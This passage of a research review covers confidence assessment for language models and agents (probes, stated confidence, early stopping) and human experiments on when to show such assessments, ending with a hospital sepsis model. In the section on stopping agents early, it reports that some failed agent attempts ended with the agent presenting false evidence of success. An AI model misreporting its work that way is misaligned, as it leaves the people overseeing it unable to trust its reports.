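A probe can also stop an answer before the model finishes it. On a set of difficult factual questions, Llama-3.3-70B attempted about 80% and got less than 30% of those right. Stopping answers when the probe's score got too high raised the share of attempted answers that were right, but reducing errors meaningfully also meant losing about half of the correct answers. Obeso and colleagues consider this too unreliable for practical use.

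Probes may save more time when the model reasons at length. In *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026), once the model had written 128 tokens, probes predicted whether its solution to a mathematics problem would be correct, with an AUROC of about 0.82. At 50 tokens a second, that prediction would arrive in under 3 seconds, while a solution of 5,000 tokens would take 100 seconds.

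### Asking the model for a number

Many developers cannot see a model's activations because they use it through a company's online service, but they can still prompt it for a confidence estimate. *Let the Model Distribute Its Doubt* (2025) describes two common ways to do this: requesting one answer with a confidence score, or requesting several guesses with a probability for each.

*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (2026) traced stated confidence through the model and found that a representation of it forms while the model is answering, before anyone asks for it. This representation also contains information beyond the probabilities of the individual tokens.

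The usefulness of stated confidence depends heavily on the model. In tests reported in *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (2026), it was the best or second-best method on every dataset for gpt-oss-20b, but for Qwen3-8B it did not consistently beat random numbers. An assessment that works can therefore stop working when a developer changes models, without any error message.

Stated confidence also tends to be too high. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) examined 3,020 predictions by a model trained to forecast events. Predictions with a stated confidence of 93% were right 70% of the time, and those with 75% were right 44% of the time. The average gap between stated probability and observed frequency was 9.3 percentage points, compared with 4.4 for a probe on the same model.

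Developers can correct a consistent gap if they have enough cases with known outcomes. They can also ask several times and combine the numbers. *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* (2026) found that this improved the results in most settings. But it again requires the extra time and computation of sampling. It can also make a very accurate model look less reliable than it is, because one stray answer noticeably lowers the combined score.

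### Predicting success before there is an answer

An assessment based on the question alone could arrive before the model has written anything. In the 4-second example, a person or program could send a hard question elsewhere after 0.2 seconds.

*No Answer Needed* (Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues, 2025) recorded activations in models with 7 to 70 billion parameters after they had read a question but before they produced a token. Linear probes trained on general trivia also predicted success on other sets of factual questions, and did so better than the models' own stated predictions.

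Long reasoning makes it harder to predict at the start whether a model will succeed. A model that reasons for several minutes may solve a problem that looked too hard at first, or make a mistake on one that looked easy. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) tested gpt-oss-20b with a high reasoning setting. A linear probe reached an AUROC of only 0.64, while a small neural network using the same kind of signals reached 0.76.

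### New subjects

The trivia result suggests a single probe could cover many subjects, but other studies found much worse transfer. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (2025) reports that every detector it tested did no better than random on unfamiliar data. *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?* (2026) warns developers not to assume one detector will work across all applications.

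A probe can do worse than random on a dataset it wasn't trained on. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) trained probes on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that tests whether models answer truthfully. On questions from the same set, the probes for all models with at least a billion parameters had an AUROC above 0.87. On HaluEval, another collection of correct and incorrect text, the AUROC for most models was between 0.18 and 0.33.

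*The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) offers an explanation for why linear probes often fail on tasks they weren't trained on. A linear probe measures a model's activations along one direction. Most pairs of probes trained on different tasks had nearly unrelated directions, and a probe worked on another task only if its direction was similar to that of the probe trained on that task.

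Probes that work on new material have mostly been tested on material related to their training data. *Knowing When to Quit* (2026) reports little loss in performance when a probe is moved between two sets of mathematics problems. Obeso and colleagues' probes worked well on short trivia questions after training only on long answers, but probes trained on short answers scored about 0.10 lower on long answers than probes trained on long ones.

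Even when two datasets share a task name, a probe trained on one may not work well on the other. *Grounding Probes* (2026) trained probes on a collection that included question answering and summaries, then tested them on another collection. Depending on the model, the AUROC was 0.84 to 0.94 for question answering but only 0.64 to 0.70 for summaries.

How well probes work also depends on the model. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), probes on a Llama model beat a baseline that always guesses the more common outcome by 19 percentage points on familiar data and 15 points on new data. Probes on Gemma and Qwen models beat the baseline on familiar data but did worse than it on new data.

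Developers can check whether a probe works on their own subject with a fairly small test set. With 100 correct and 100 incorrect answers, an AUROC of 0.75 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.68 to 0.82, which is enough to rule out a useless probe. If the model is wrong only 2% of the time, though, collecting 100 incorrect answers would take about 5,000 questions.

### New models

When a company replaces its model, the old probe's weights no longer match the new activations. Developers then have several options.

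Developers can keep the old model and its probe to check the new model's text. Obeso and colleagues found that this usually lowered the AUROC by only 0.02 to 0.04. But running all the text through the old model adds computation, and the probes were less accurate on text from larger models. The old probe may therefore miss more mistakes when the new model is stronger.

*Relative Representations* translates activations between models by describing them in terms of a shared set of reference points, so that a probe trained on one model can work unchanged on another. On mathematics problems, transferring a probe this way lowered the AUROC by 3.8 percentage points. But on TruthfulQA, every probe transferred to Llama-3.2-3B from another model performed near chance, although a probe trained on Llama-3.2-3B itself worked well.

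Training a new probe is safer but requires labelled answers. Obeso and colleagues needed only 2,000 long answers per model to reach an AUROC of 0.87 to 0.90 on three further models. At a hypothetical $0.50 per answer, labelling them would cost $1,000 per model. That adds one cent to each answer if the probe is used on 100,000 answers, but 50 cents if a small office needs only 2,000 before the next replacement. For the same money, the office could have every answer fully checked instead, though it would wait longer for the results.

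The old labels may also be reusable. A probe for one model did almost as well when trained on labelled text from another model as when trained on text from its own model. Developers still need time to test the resulting probe. If a new model arrives every three months and the work takes two weeks, people will have no tested probe about 15% of the time.

### Agents that judge their own chances

A software agent is a language model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a search engine or a command line. Sampling ten more attempts at a 40-minute task, one after another, would take nearly seven hours. Running them in parallel requires ten copies of the files and programs the agent works on, so that the attempts do not interfere with one another. For this reason, *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) lists fast, low-compute estimates for use during a task as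 an open problem.

Asking for a probability is much cheaper. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, tested this on 100 programming tasks that each took an agent up to about 15 minutes. A second agent, built on the same model, estimated the chance of success before the work began, at three points during it and after it was finished. The average estimates were:

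| When the agent gave the estimate | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the work | 70% | 99% | 64% |
| A quarter of the way through | 67% | 87% | 58% |
| Halfway | 63% | 80% | 37% |
| Three quarters of the way through | 47% | 67% | 17% |
| After the work | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| After the work, when told to look for bugs | 61% | 62% | 47% |
| **Actual success rate** | **35%** | **22%** | **27%** |

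The estimates fell during the work, and most got closer to the actual rate, but they fell about as much on tasks that succeeded as on tasks that failed. Halfway through, Claude's estimates were on average only 10 points too high, but their AUROC was 0.52, so they were almost no help in deciding which tasks to stop.

Estimates made before the work had AUROCs of 0.53 to 0.64, slightly higher than the 0.51 to 0.58 for ordinary reviews done afterwards. The differences were not statistically significant with only 100 tasks. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible-looking solution distracts the reviewer from how hard the task is.

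Telling the reviewer to look for bugs raised the cost of a review from $0.23 to $0.52. For GPT, it lowered the estimates for good and bad solutions by almost the same amount. A simple numerical correction could have done this better at no cost. For Gemini and Claude, it appeared to lower the estimates for bad solutions more than those for good ones, though this difference could be due to chance.

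Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, had ten models estimate their chance of success after each tool use on 499 programming tasks. All were overconfident, and only GPT-4o became substantially less overconfident as it worked. The Claude Sonnet models became more confident as they worked, the opposite of what Kaddour and colleagues later found for Claude Opus 4.5. The wording of the instructions may partly explain the difference, because Kaddour and colleagues told the second agent to look for signs of confusion.

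In another experiment by Barkan and colleagues, models could accept or decline a series of small programming jobs, earning $1 for each success and losing $1 for each failure. Their choices were reasonable given their stated chances of success, but those estimates were too high. After several failures, some models earned more, mainly because they accepted fewer jobs, not because they got better at judging which ones they could do.

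These studies tested models from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better. Barkan and colleagues found no general improvement in newer and larger models, although the Claude models improved at predicting success on short tasks.

### Why the halfway estimate says so little

Agents that search the web often change direction. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Last Step Matters*, tested five models on difficult research questions and recorded their stated confidence at every step. On one set of questions, 87% of attempts included at least one change of direction, and the average was 8.5. An agent's confidence in a line of search it later abandons is a poor guide to the final answer.

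When the agents finished, their stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.85. Halfway through, none of the measures scored above 0.60, and 90% of the way through, none reached 0.70. The longer attempts had an average confidence of 77% at the halfway point, but only 31% succeeded.

A warning halfway through an attempt would be nearly useless. When Li and colleagues flagged every attempt with less than 80% confidence at that point, 68% of the flagged attempts went on to fail, compared with the 62% expected from flagging at random. At the end of the attempts, 95% of those flagged using the same threshold had failed, but the flags caught only 46% of all failures.

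They therefore recommend letting the agent finish, then restarting it if its confidence is low. This produced more correct answers than making the agent reconsider partway through, for a similar number of steps. But the person has to wait for a complete attempt before learning that it probably failed, and then wait for another.

Failures were easier to predict in programming tasks. Halfway through command-line tasks, AUROCs for three models ranged from 0.66 to 0.78. Li and colleagues suggest that this is because changing files commits an agent to its approach, whereas a web search makes no lasting changes.

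Part of that better result could come from recognising hard tasks rather than failing attempts. *Continue or Restart?* (Srinivasan, Li and colleagues, 2026) separated the two using 147,002 recorded attempts at programming tasks. It compared successful and failed attempts at the same task, so recognising hard tasks could not improve a monitor's score. After 20,000 tokens of work, a trained monitor had an AUROC of 0.50, the same as guessing.

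This result covers the early part of an attempt. In the largest set of recordings, only a third of the agents had edited any code by then, which left many attempts little chance to have gone wrong. Assessing the task itself could still be useful, because a person choosing which jobs to give an agent needs to know which are too hard, and can find out without paying for 20,000 tokens of work.

### Whether to stop an agent early

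Restarting an agent because of a warning makes little sense if the warning is no more likely for bad attempts than for good ones. If the limit is 75,000 tokens and an agent is stopped after 20,000, its replacement has 55,000 left. The original agent could have used those tokens and kept what it had already learned. Srinivasan and colleagues replayed recorded agent runs under 224 combinations of limits and thresholds. In 216 of them, letting the agent continue solved more tasks at a lower average cost than restarting.

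Other studies report savings from stopping attempts early. *StopLoss* (2026) uses a small model to score an agent's latest steps. This lowered the cost per solved task by 4.5% on one set of tasks, while keeping 99% of the successful attempts, and by up to 31% on a more expensive set. *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart* (2026) saved 15% to 20% of tokens with a threshold meant to stop 5% of the attempts that would have succeeded.

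These findings are compatible with those of Srinivasan and colleagues, because giving up on a hopeless task saves money even when trying it again would not help. *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart* also lets the next attempt keep the stopped attempt's code edits. According to Srinivasan and colleagues, keeping the edits raised one model's success rate from 66.6% to 71.8% at a more aggressive threshold, while restarting without them raised it only to 66.8%.

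A visible mistake alone is not enough reason to stop an agent. *Failure as a Process* (2026) found that 71% of successful attempts had recovered from at least one error. However, agents usually kept working after an error had made success impossible, and 26% of failed attempts ended with the agent presenting false evidence of success. An agent's report that it has finished therefore needs an independent check, such as running the tests again.

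### What "near real-time" means for an agent

When a task takes hours, an assessment can take minutes and still finish in time. It can run while the agent works, so it need not delay the task unless it finds a problem. To be useful, it must finish before the agent builds hours of work on a wrong step or takes an irreversible action.

Suppose an agent works on each task for three hours, and in 30% of tasks it misunderstands the request at the start and wastes the whole run. After the first 15 minutes, a person could spend 10 minutes checking the agent's plan. If the check catches every misunderstanding, it saves the remaining 165 minutes of each run that would have been wasted. If a minute of the person's time is worth as much as a minute of the agent's, checking is worthwhile when the chance of a misunderstanding exceeds 10/165, or about 6%, which is well below the 30% in this example.

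If 30% of plans are based on a misunderstanding, the person should check every plan, which saves an average of 40 minutes per task. Checking only the plans flagged by an assessment that catches 60% of the misunderstandings and also flags 20% of the sound plans would save 27 minutes, even if the assessment were instant and free, because the person would no longer see the other 40% of misunderstandings.

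If only 3% of tasks began with a misunderstanding, checking every plan would waste an average of 5 minutes per task, whereas the same assessment would save about 1 minute. A perfectly accurate assessment would save nearly 5 minutes, so improving accuracy could save up to 4 more minutes per task, while making the assessment faster would save almost no additional time.

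## Experiments with people: whether an assessment helps and when it must arrive

An assessment can improve a decision only if it changes what the person would otherwise have done, and does so in the right cases. Researchers have tested this by giving an assessment to some people and not others, or by showing it at different times.

### Pilots with an icing aid

Ice on an aircraft can make it lose lift and stall. McGuirl and Sarter (2006), in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, tested a neural-network aid that helps pilots detect and respond to ice. Thirty instructor pilots each flew 28 approaches in a moving simulator. Half of them knew only the aid's overall reliability, as with the search robot's plain display. The other half saw a continually updated display of the aid's confidence in its own performance, which is similar to the robot's floor-aware display.

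The pilots with the updated display had significantly fewer icing-related stalls. They were also more likely to reverse their first response to the ice when it did not work. A fixed reliability figure can't help pilots much with that decision.

The pilots with the updated display also estimated the aid's accuracy more precisely, even though the researchers had told the other group the aid's overall reliability. Evidently, people who are told a figure at the start may not still believe it later.

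With only 15 pilots in each group, an experiment like this will usually detect only large differences, and it may overestimate their size. The groups also differed in two ways, since one group's information was both specific to the situation and continually changing. Another group that saw the aid's confidence only once, at the start of each encounter with ice, would have shown how much the updates contributed. The reversals suggest that the updates did contribute, since pilots made them after their first response had failed.

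### Approving and supervising robots

Israelsen and colleagues describe an experiment with 255 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs. Participants supervised a simulated version of the delivery truck that has to evade thieves. They saw a map of each delivery and decided whether to authorise or cancel it. Depending on their group, they also saw a report in words on the expected outcome, a report on the quality of the truck's planning, both reports or neither. Their pay rose with each successful delivery, fell slightly with each cancellation and fell heavily when the truck was captured on a delivery they had authorised.

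The group that saw both reports completed significantly more deliveries on average than the other groups. One possible reason is that people who saw only the outcome report could not tell when poor planning had distorted it.

Completed deliveries don't fully measure judgement, though, because someone who authorised every delivery would complete the most deliveries and lose the most trucks. The penalties discouraged this, but the number of captures would be a better test of whether the reports helped people tell good deliveries from bad ones.

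People who saw both reports trusted the truck's software only slightly more. Israelsen and colleagues take this as a good sign, because the deliveries were difficult and a large increase in trust would have suggested that people were impressed just by seeing a report.

Conlon, Szafir and Ahmed (2022), in *Investigating the Effects of Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment on Trust and Performance*, gave people more control. Their 155 participants guided a simulated robot across a grid. They could switch between driving it by hand and letting it drive itself, or abandon the task. Driving into a crater ended the task, and debris could knock the robot off course while it drove itself. Participants started each task with 5 bonus points and lost all 5 for failing, 3 for abandoning the task and 0.1 for every move they made by hand.

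In some tasks, a line above the map reported the robot's confidence in reaching the goal, from "very bad" to "very good". For about half the participants, the report came from 100 simulated runs, and for the others the software picked it at random. Every participant also did tasks without a report. Separately, the researchers gave some participants a robot that drove well and others a robot that chose half its moves at random.

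Participants failed significantly less often with informed reports than with no report. Conlon and colleagues describe the effect as moderate, with a Cramér's V of 0.22, where 0 means no association and 1 means a perfect one. But the test result they report implies a V of about 0.15, which is usually considered small. In this task, whether the robot was a good or bad driver had a much larger effect than the report, with a V of about 0.36.

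Participants abandoned more tasks when they saw a report, which reduces failures without adding successes, so the drop in failures does not mean that success rose by the same amount. The statistical test treated each task as independent, although each participant did about eight, so the evidence is weaker than the same number of independent tasks would provide.

To measure the choice of control mode, Conlon and colleagues compared the number of moves that the robot and the person made:

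control proportion = (robot's moves − person's moves) / (robot's moves + person's moves)

The result is 0.5 if the robot makes 15 moves and the person makes 5, 1 if the robot does all of the driving, and −1 if the person does. Participants drove significantly more themselves when the report was "bad" or "very bad" than when it was better. But they tended to follow the report whether or not it was accurate, so an inaccurate self-assessment can lead people to choose the wrong control mode.

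The wording may also have misled participants. "Fair" meant that the robot was equally likely to exceed or fall short of the standard, which in this task was close to a 50% chance of falling into a crater. A participant who let such a robot drive would keep 2.5 of the 5 points on average, while one who drove carefully by hand over 20 squares would keep 3. Yet participants left significantly more of the driving to a "fair" robot than to a "bad" one, and the analysis found no clear difference between "fair" and "good".

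Trust depended far more on how the robot drove than on what it reported. Better driving raised ratings of reliability and capability by about one standard deviation. Informed reports raised both ratings slightly, but neither increase was statistically significant.

It is unclear how much of the benefit came from accurate information, because Conlon and colleagues compared informed reports with no reports but left random reports out of that test. If random reports also reduced failures, the explanation might be that any report makes people more careful. Conlon and colleagues also write that the simulations behind the informed reports used the good driver's rules. If that was also true for the robot that drove badly, its "informed" reports were too optimistic.

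Israelsen and colleagues say that a later study with a real robot, in which people could see the physical consequences of a failure, produced similar findings.

Neither the delivery experiment nor the grid experiment tests the timing of the report, because participants received it before the robot set off. Conlon and colleagues warn that such a report can quickly become out of date in longer or more complex tasks, and that people may then push the robot beyond its limits. They later developed their event-triggered method to address this problem.

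### What people do with a percentage

Words such as "fair" are open to interpretation, but people can misuse numbers too. In *The Effects of Automation Expertise and System Confidence on Trust Behaviors* (2009), Spain and Bliss showed 41 students simulated radar images for one second each. An automated aid then gave a calibrated confidence of 75%, 50% or 25% that the image contained a target, and the students decided whether it did.

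For the clearer images, with 24 images at each level, the averages were:

| Aid's confidence | Images with a target | "Target" answers | False alarms by students | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 18 | 18.4 | 3.8 (63% of images without a target) | 70% |
| 50% | 12 | 12.5 | 4.8 (40%) | 62% |
| 25% | 6 | 8.2 | 4.7 (26%) | 70% |

Spain and Bliss report the average number of "target" answers and the false alarm percentages. The numbers of false alarms and the share of correct answers can be calculated from these figures.

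The students answered "target" about as often as targets occurred. Matching answers to probabilities in this way is a poor rule, although it looks like sensible use of the aid. In the cases marked 75%, someone who ignored the image and answered "target" at random 75% of the time would be right only 62.5% of the time, compared with 75% for someone who always answered "target".

The students looked at the images, but at the 75% and 25% levels they were right less often than if they had always chosen the more likely answer. At 50%, where the aid gave no help, they were right 62% of the time using their own judgement. If they had chosen the more likely answer at the other two levels and used their own judgement only at 50%, they would have been right about 71% of the time overall, compared with 67%. As with Chow's rule for handing over cases, the decision depends on which side of a threshold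 the probability falls.

Spain and Bliss's results suggest another drawback. The students' false alarm rate rose with the aid's confidence, from 26% to 63%, which resembles automation bias, the habit of using an automated cue in place of one's own thinking. However, when confidence was 75%, only six of 24 images lacked a target, so the students gave slightly fewer false alarms in total at that level than at the others. Whether the higher rate matters depends on how often the aid will be confident when there is no target.

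The aid's reputation also affected how people interpreted the same number. Spain and Bliss told some students that the aid was advanced and others that it was obsolete. On blurred images marked 75%, the first group answered "target" 85% of the time and the second 74%. On clear images, the description made no significant difference. A good reputation may therefore have the most influence when people are least able to check the answer.

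A designer who knows how bad each kind of mistake is could display a recommended action, such as "check this one yourself", next to the probability. This would spare people the calculation, but the recommendation would be wrong for anyone to whom the mistakes matter more or less than the designer assumed.

### Before or after the person decides

Waiting doesn't have to waste time if the person can work on the problem in the meantime, but they may have made up their mind by the time the assessment arrives.

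*Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2023) varied the timing of an AI recommendation and its explanation, rather than of a competency assessment. Participants solved logic puzzles in which they chose medicines for sick aliens. The best medicine scored 1, a second-best one 0.5 and a wrong one 0. The AI recommended the best medicine in 60% of cases, the second-best in 20% and a wrong one in 20%, so it would average 0.70 on its own.

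In the main experiment, 316 people worked for 20 minutes. Some received no advice, some received it with the puzzle and some received it after giving a first answer, which they could then change. A mixed group received one of these formats at random for each puzzle. Half of the conditions added a timer that recommended 60 seconds per puzzle and turned red when the time ran out, although people could carry on. The results were:

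| Advice | Score, no timer | Seconds per puzzle, no timer | Flawed advice accepted, no timer | Score, timer | Seconds per puzzle, timer | Flawed advice accepted, timer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.66 | 86 | – | 0.51 | 44 | – |
| With the puzzle | 0.77 | 76 | 41% | 0.74 | 41 | 59% |
| After a first answer | 0.79 | 79 | 36% | 0.76 | 55 | 44% |
| Mixed | 0.73 | 76 | 50% | 0.73 | 54 | 44% |

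"Flawed advice" means a wrong or second-best recommendation. Without the timer, the groups that received advice did not differ significantly. With the timer, people who saw the advice first were significantly faster than those who saw it later and scored about the same. At those speeds, the people who saw it first would finish 88 puzzles an hour, compared with 65 for the others.

People who saw the AI's advice first also accepted flawed advice more often. In 100 puzzles, they would accept about 24 flawed recommendations, compared with 18 for people who answered first. Their average score was barely lower, presumably because they also accepted more good advice. This depends on the AI being right most of the time. If conditions changed and the AI became less accurate, their scores would probably fall more than those of people who answered first.

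Time pressure can also have lasting effects. In an earlier experiment with 159 people, Swaroop and colleagues switched the timer on and off every five minutes. People who had worked with the timer stayed fast after it was switched off. Staff who learn to skim an assessment during busy periods may keep skimming it when they have time to read it properly.

One explanation for these effects is anchoring, the tendency to start from the first piece of information and adjust too little. People may anchor on the advice if they see it first, or on their own answer if they give that first. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy found a similar effect of timing when people watched contestants on the television show *Golden Balls* and predicted whether they would cooperate. An algorithm that predicted this significantly better than people did flagged videos in which cooperation or defection was likely. Participants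 relied significantly more on the flags when they saw them before the video than when they saw them afterwards.

A late assessment can also leave too little time to reconsider. Swaroop and colleagues cite a finding by Cao and colleagues that giving people less time to revise an answer usually reduced their reliance on the advice, while giving them less time to form the first answer had no consistent effect. Swaroop and colleagues also cite a study by Rastogi and colleagues in which extra time weakened anchoring on the AI's recommendation.

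An assessment can lose much of its influence before the deadline for action. If a warning arrives ten seconds before the last safe moment to act but five seconds after the operator has settled on a plan, it meets the deadline but may still have little effect.

The best time to show an assessment depends on whether it is meant to correct too much reliance on the system or too little. If people rely on the system too much, letting them answer first reduces the risk that they copy its mistakes. It also gives a slow assessment time to finish. People without advice took 44 seconds per puzzle under time pressure, so an assessment that took 20 seconds would usually have been ready before they answered. If people rely too little on a system that is better than they are, as in the *Golden Balls* experiment, the assessment should come first.

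None of these experiments tested a warning that the advice might be wrong. If people anchor on a recommendation, a warning a few seconds later may not fully undo the effect. This is a reason to be cautious about showing a language model's answer before its confidence. Showing both together would be safer when the person might act immediately.

Answering first is also impractical for many drivers. The fastest group in the experiment took 41 seconds per puzzle, while the driver in the earlier example had only 6 seconds before reaching the hazard.

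### Different formats for different people

Swaroop and colleagues found that people who accepted a lot of flawed advice in the first half of the session tended to do so in the second half. They divided the participants who saw a mix of formats under time pressure into two equal groups by how much flawed advice each person accepted, then compared the groups on puzzles of different difficulty.

On hard puzzles, people who relied heavily on the AI scored 55% when the advice came first and 70% when they had to answer before seeing it. The others scored about the same either way and were usually faster when the advice came first. A system could therefore usually show its advice immediately, but ask people who rely heavily on it to answer first when the case is hard.

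This analysis was exploratory, so the proposal needs a separate test. The researchers also found that only the people who relied less on flawed advice did better than both the AI alone and people working without it. The grouping itself partly produces that result, because accepting flawed advice lowers a person's score. A second analysis is more convincing. The researchers grouped people by their reliance in the first half of the session and measured their scores in the second half. The pattern remained, although one result fell just short of significance.

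Personality tests did little to predict who would rely too much on advice. A system would probably have to learn this by observing each person's decisions, which requires cases where someone later finds that the advice was wrong.

Switching between formats may itself lower scores. In the experiment with the alternating timer, people who saw a random mix under time pressure scored 0.65, compared with 0.72 for those who always saw the advice first and 0.75 for those who always saw it afterwards. There was no significant difference in the larger experiment.

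### Constant updates, occasional warnings and alarm fatigue

In the pilot experiment, pilots with a constantly changing display had fewer stalls, even though flying an approach in icing conditions is demanding work. This is evidence against the common objection that the constant updates of near real-time assessment distract people. Other common objections are that people stop noticing constant updates, and that frequent warnings cause alarm fatigue, in which people stop responding because so many warnings are false. The experiment's 28 approaches are too few to show whether pilots would keep looking at the display after hundreds of uneventful flights.

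People can also overlook an update. In simulator tests of cockpit weather displays, pilots have missed many symbol changes, even after designers made the symbols more prominent. Format can help, since pilots have judged runway winds faster from a picture than from text, without losing accuracy. But a silent change on a display is still a poor way to deliver an urgent warning.

Concern about false alarms is better supported. Spain and Bliss cite earlier work by Bliss suggesting that an automated system's false alarms can sometimes do more damage than its misses. Their own results suggest how this might happen. If people respond to warnings in proportion to how often the warnings are correct, as the students did with percentages, they will ignore many that they should act on.

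This could change the best threshold. In the earlier example of handing over cases, when handwork cost 5 units, it was slightly better to flag the 6% group as well as the 40% group. If people match their responses to the reliability of the warnings, the result is very different:

| Cases flagged | Warnings that are false | Saving per case if people heed every warning | Saving per case if they match |
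|---|---|---|---|
| 40% risk only | 60% | 3.5 units | 1.4 units |
| 40% and 6% risk | 77% | 3.6 units | 0.8 units |

The additional warnings would help people who heeded every warning but harm people who matched how often they heeded warnings to how reliable the warnings were. Adding them would lower the warnings' average reliability, so these people would also ignore more of the warnings about the riskiest cases. A possible remedy is to make the two levels easy to tell apart, for example by using a sound only for the riskier group. People could then respond to each level separately.

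The table is an extrapolation from Spain and Bliss, who studied confidence levels in a detection task and gave feedback after every answer. People who do not learn whether a warning was right might respond quite differently.

Software can also reduce the number of warnings by showing one only when the person seems to be relying on the system too much or too little. Okamura and Yamada note in *Calibrating Trust in Autonomous Systems in a Dynamic Environment* that many studies have examined continuous displays, while few have looked at how to detect and correct misplaced trust. The search robot's software could alert an operator who lets the robot drive itself across rubble when steering by hand would be more likely to succeed, and show nothing to an operator who has already taken over.

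A related 2020 study by the same researchers found that every kind of cue tested improved people's trust calibration compared with no cue. This does not show that occasional cues are better than a continuous display. The approach also requires an estimate of how well the person would do the task. The cue can appear only after the person has begun to rely on the system wrongly, so a driver might not have time to correct the mistake.

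Showing advice less often can also give it more influence. In the experiment by Swaroop and colleagues, people in the mixed group saw advice alongside only some of the puzzles. Without time pressure, they accepted flawed advice shown this way significantly more often than people who saw advice alongside every puzzle. Under time pressure, they were not significantly more likely to accept it.

The same effect could make a rare low-competency warning more persuasive, which would help if the warning were accurate. But people might also take the absence of a warning as a guarantee. A small, steady indicator with a separate alert for serious changes might reduce both problems, though these experiments did not test that combination.

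### Short sessions and rare failures

The laboratory systems were wrong much more often than many systems in daily use. In the alien puzzles, 40% of the recommendations were flawed, so someone who completed 29 puzzles would see about 12 flawed recommendations. If 1% were flawed, that person would have a 75% chance of seeing none. Seeing 12 flawed recommendations at that rate would take around 1,200 puzzles, or more than 13 hours at 41 seconds each.

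Researchers therefore have a practical reason to use unreliable systems, but frequent mistakes give participants a reason to stay alert. Participants may be more attentive in these experiments than they would be after a month of correct answers. Alarm fatigue is especially hard to study in a session of an hour or less if it builds up over weeks.

The feedback people get also differs between settings. Spain and Bliss told students after every image whether they had been right, and people supervising a simulated robot can see it fall into a crater. Staff on a hospital ward may learn outcomes late or never, so they have little chance to discover that an assessment is poor. People in the grid experiment tended to follow even random reports.

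Participants in the online experiments also risked only part of their pay and had only one task. The experiment with instructor pilots was the most realistic of these, because the pilots were experts doing something close to their real work. But pilots still expect something to go wrong in a simulator session.

Swaroop and colleagues add that their puzzles put all the necessary information on the screen, and participants could easily check the AI's explanations. A doctor often relies on knowledge that is not on the screen and may have no quick way to check a program's reasoning. Letting people answer first could be more valuable for doctors, because they have independent knowledge to contribute, or less valuable if they pay little attention to the advice after reaching a diagnosis.

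## Records from hospitals, roads and software work

Records of systems in daily use can cover months of routine work. The time available to act on an assessment varies by setting. Hospital staff may have hours to act on a warning, a driver approaching a stopped car has seconds, and a programmer can often answer a software agent's question at a convenient time.

### A sepsis model that can decline to predict

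Sepsis is a reaction to infection that damages the body's own organs, and treatment works better the earlier it starts. Shashikumar, Wardi and colleagues (2021), in *Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say “I don’t know”*, describe COMPOSER, a model that predicts sepsis from hospital records but makes no prediction when a patient's data look unfamiliar. It works in three stages:

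1. It converts vital signs, laboratory results and the timing of measurements into a compact list of numbers, designed to be robust to missing data and local hospital routines.
2. It compares this list with stored examples from patients with and without sepsis. If the match is too poor, it labels the case "indeterminate" and stops.
3. Otherwise, a neural network calculates the patient's risk.

The second stage uses conformal prediction to decide whether to answer at all. It can catch typing errors and missing results as well as unusual patients. Without it, a patient with few measurements might get a low score, which could falsely reassure staff.

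Shashikumar and colleagues trained and tested COMPOSER on past records of 515,720 patients from two US health systems. In emergency departments, it made no prediction in 14% to 16% of checks on patients without sepsis and 7% to 10% of checks on patients with it. In the median test group, 1.1% of patients with sepsis received no prediction at any relevant check.

At one hospital, the researchers could compare COMPOSER with a commercial sepsis model from Epic, which supplies electronic record systems. They write that no existing sepsis model had a built-in check for unfamiliar cases. The share of cases that Epic's model caught can be calculated from its other results:

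| Measure | COMPOSER, emergency | Epic, emergency | COMPOSER, intensive care | Epic, intensive care |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis cases caught | 80% | About 52% | 80% | About 81% |
| False alarms per patient per hour | 0.047 | 0.050 | 0.029 | 0.132 |
| Alarms that were correct | 21% | 36% | 36% | 31% |
| Median time from alarm to clinical suspicion of infection | 1.0 hour | 0.1 hours | 8.4 hours | 3.5 hours |
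| Median time from alarm to antibiotics order | 2.1 hours | 0.6 hours | 12.2 hours | 10.2 hours |

In a 20-bed intensive care unit, Epic's model would give 2.6 false alarms an hour and COMPOSER 0.6, and both would catch about the same share of cases. In the emergency department, the two had similar false alarm rates, but COMPOSER caught many more cases, and earlier. Half of the Epic alarms there came either after staff suspected an infection or at most six minutes before, and a quarter came at least 54 minutes after.

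The shares of correct alarms are hard to reconcile with the other emergency department figures in the table, which suggest that COMPOSER's share should be higher than Epic's. The researchers may have counted the two models' alarms differently.

This comparison also does not isolate the effect of the check for unfamiliar cases, because the models differ in many other ways. Shashikumar and colleagues also compared COMPOSER with a plain neural network, and COMPOSER gave 78% fewer false alarms in emergency care and 86% fewer in intensive care at the second health system. But the plain network also appears to have lacked COMPOSER's first stage, so some of the improvement may have come from better handling of missing data.

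About half of COMPOSER's false sepsis alarms were for patients who had, or soon developed, another serious problem, such as needing a ventilator, so a false alarm can still bring a nurse to a patient who needs attention.

Shashikumar and colleagues acknowledge that it is not obvious how staff should treat an indeterminate case differently from a low-risk one. They suggest separating out the indeterminate cases with missing data, for which the software could recommend more laboratory tests.

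### The alert in two emergency departments

*Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* (Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues, 2024) reports the results of introducing COMPOSER in two San Diego emergency departments in December 2022. The software collects each patient's data once an hour and estimates the risk of sepsis in the next four hours. If the risk exceeds a threshold, an alert with the main reasons appears when a nurse opens the patient's chart.

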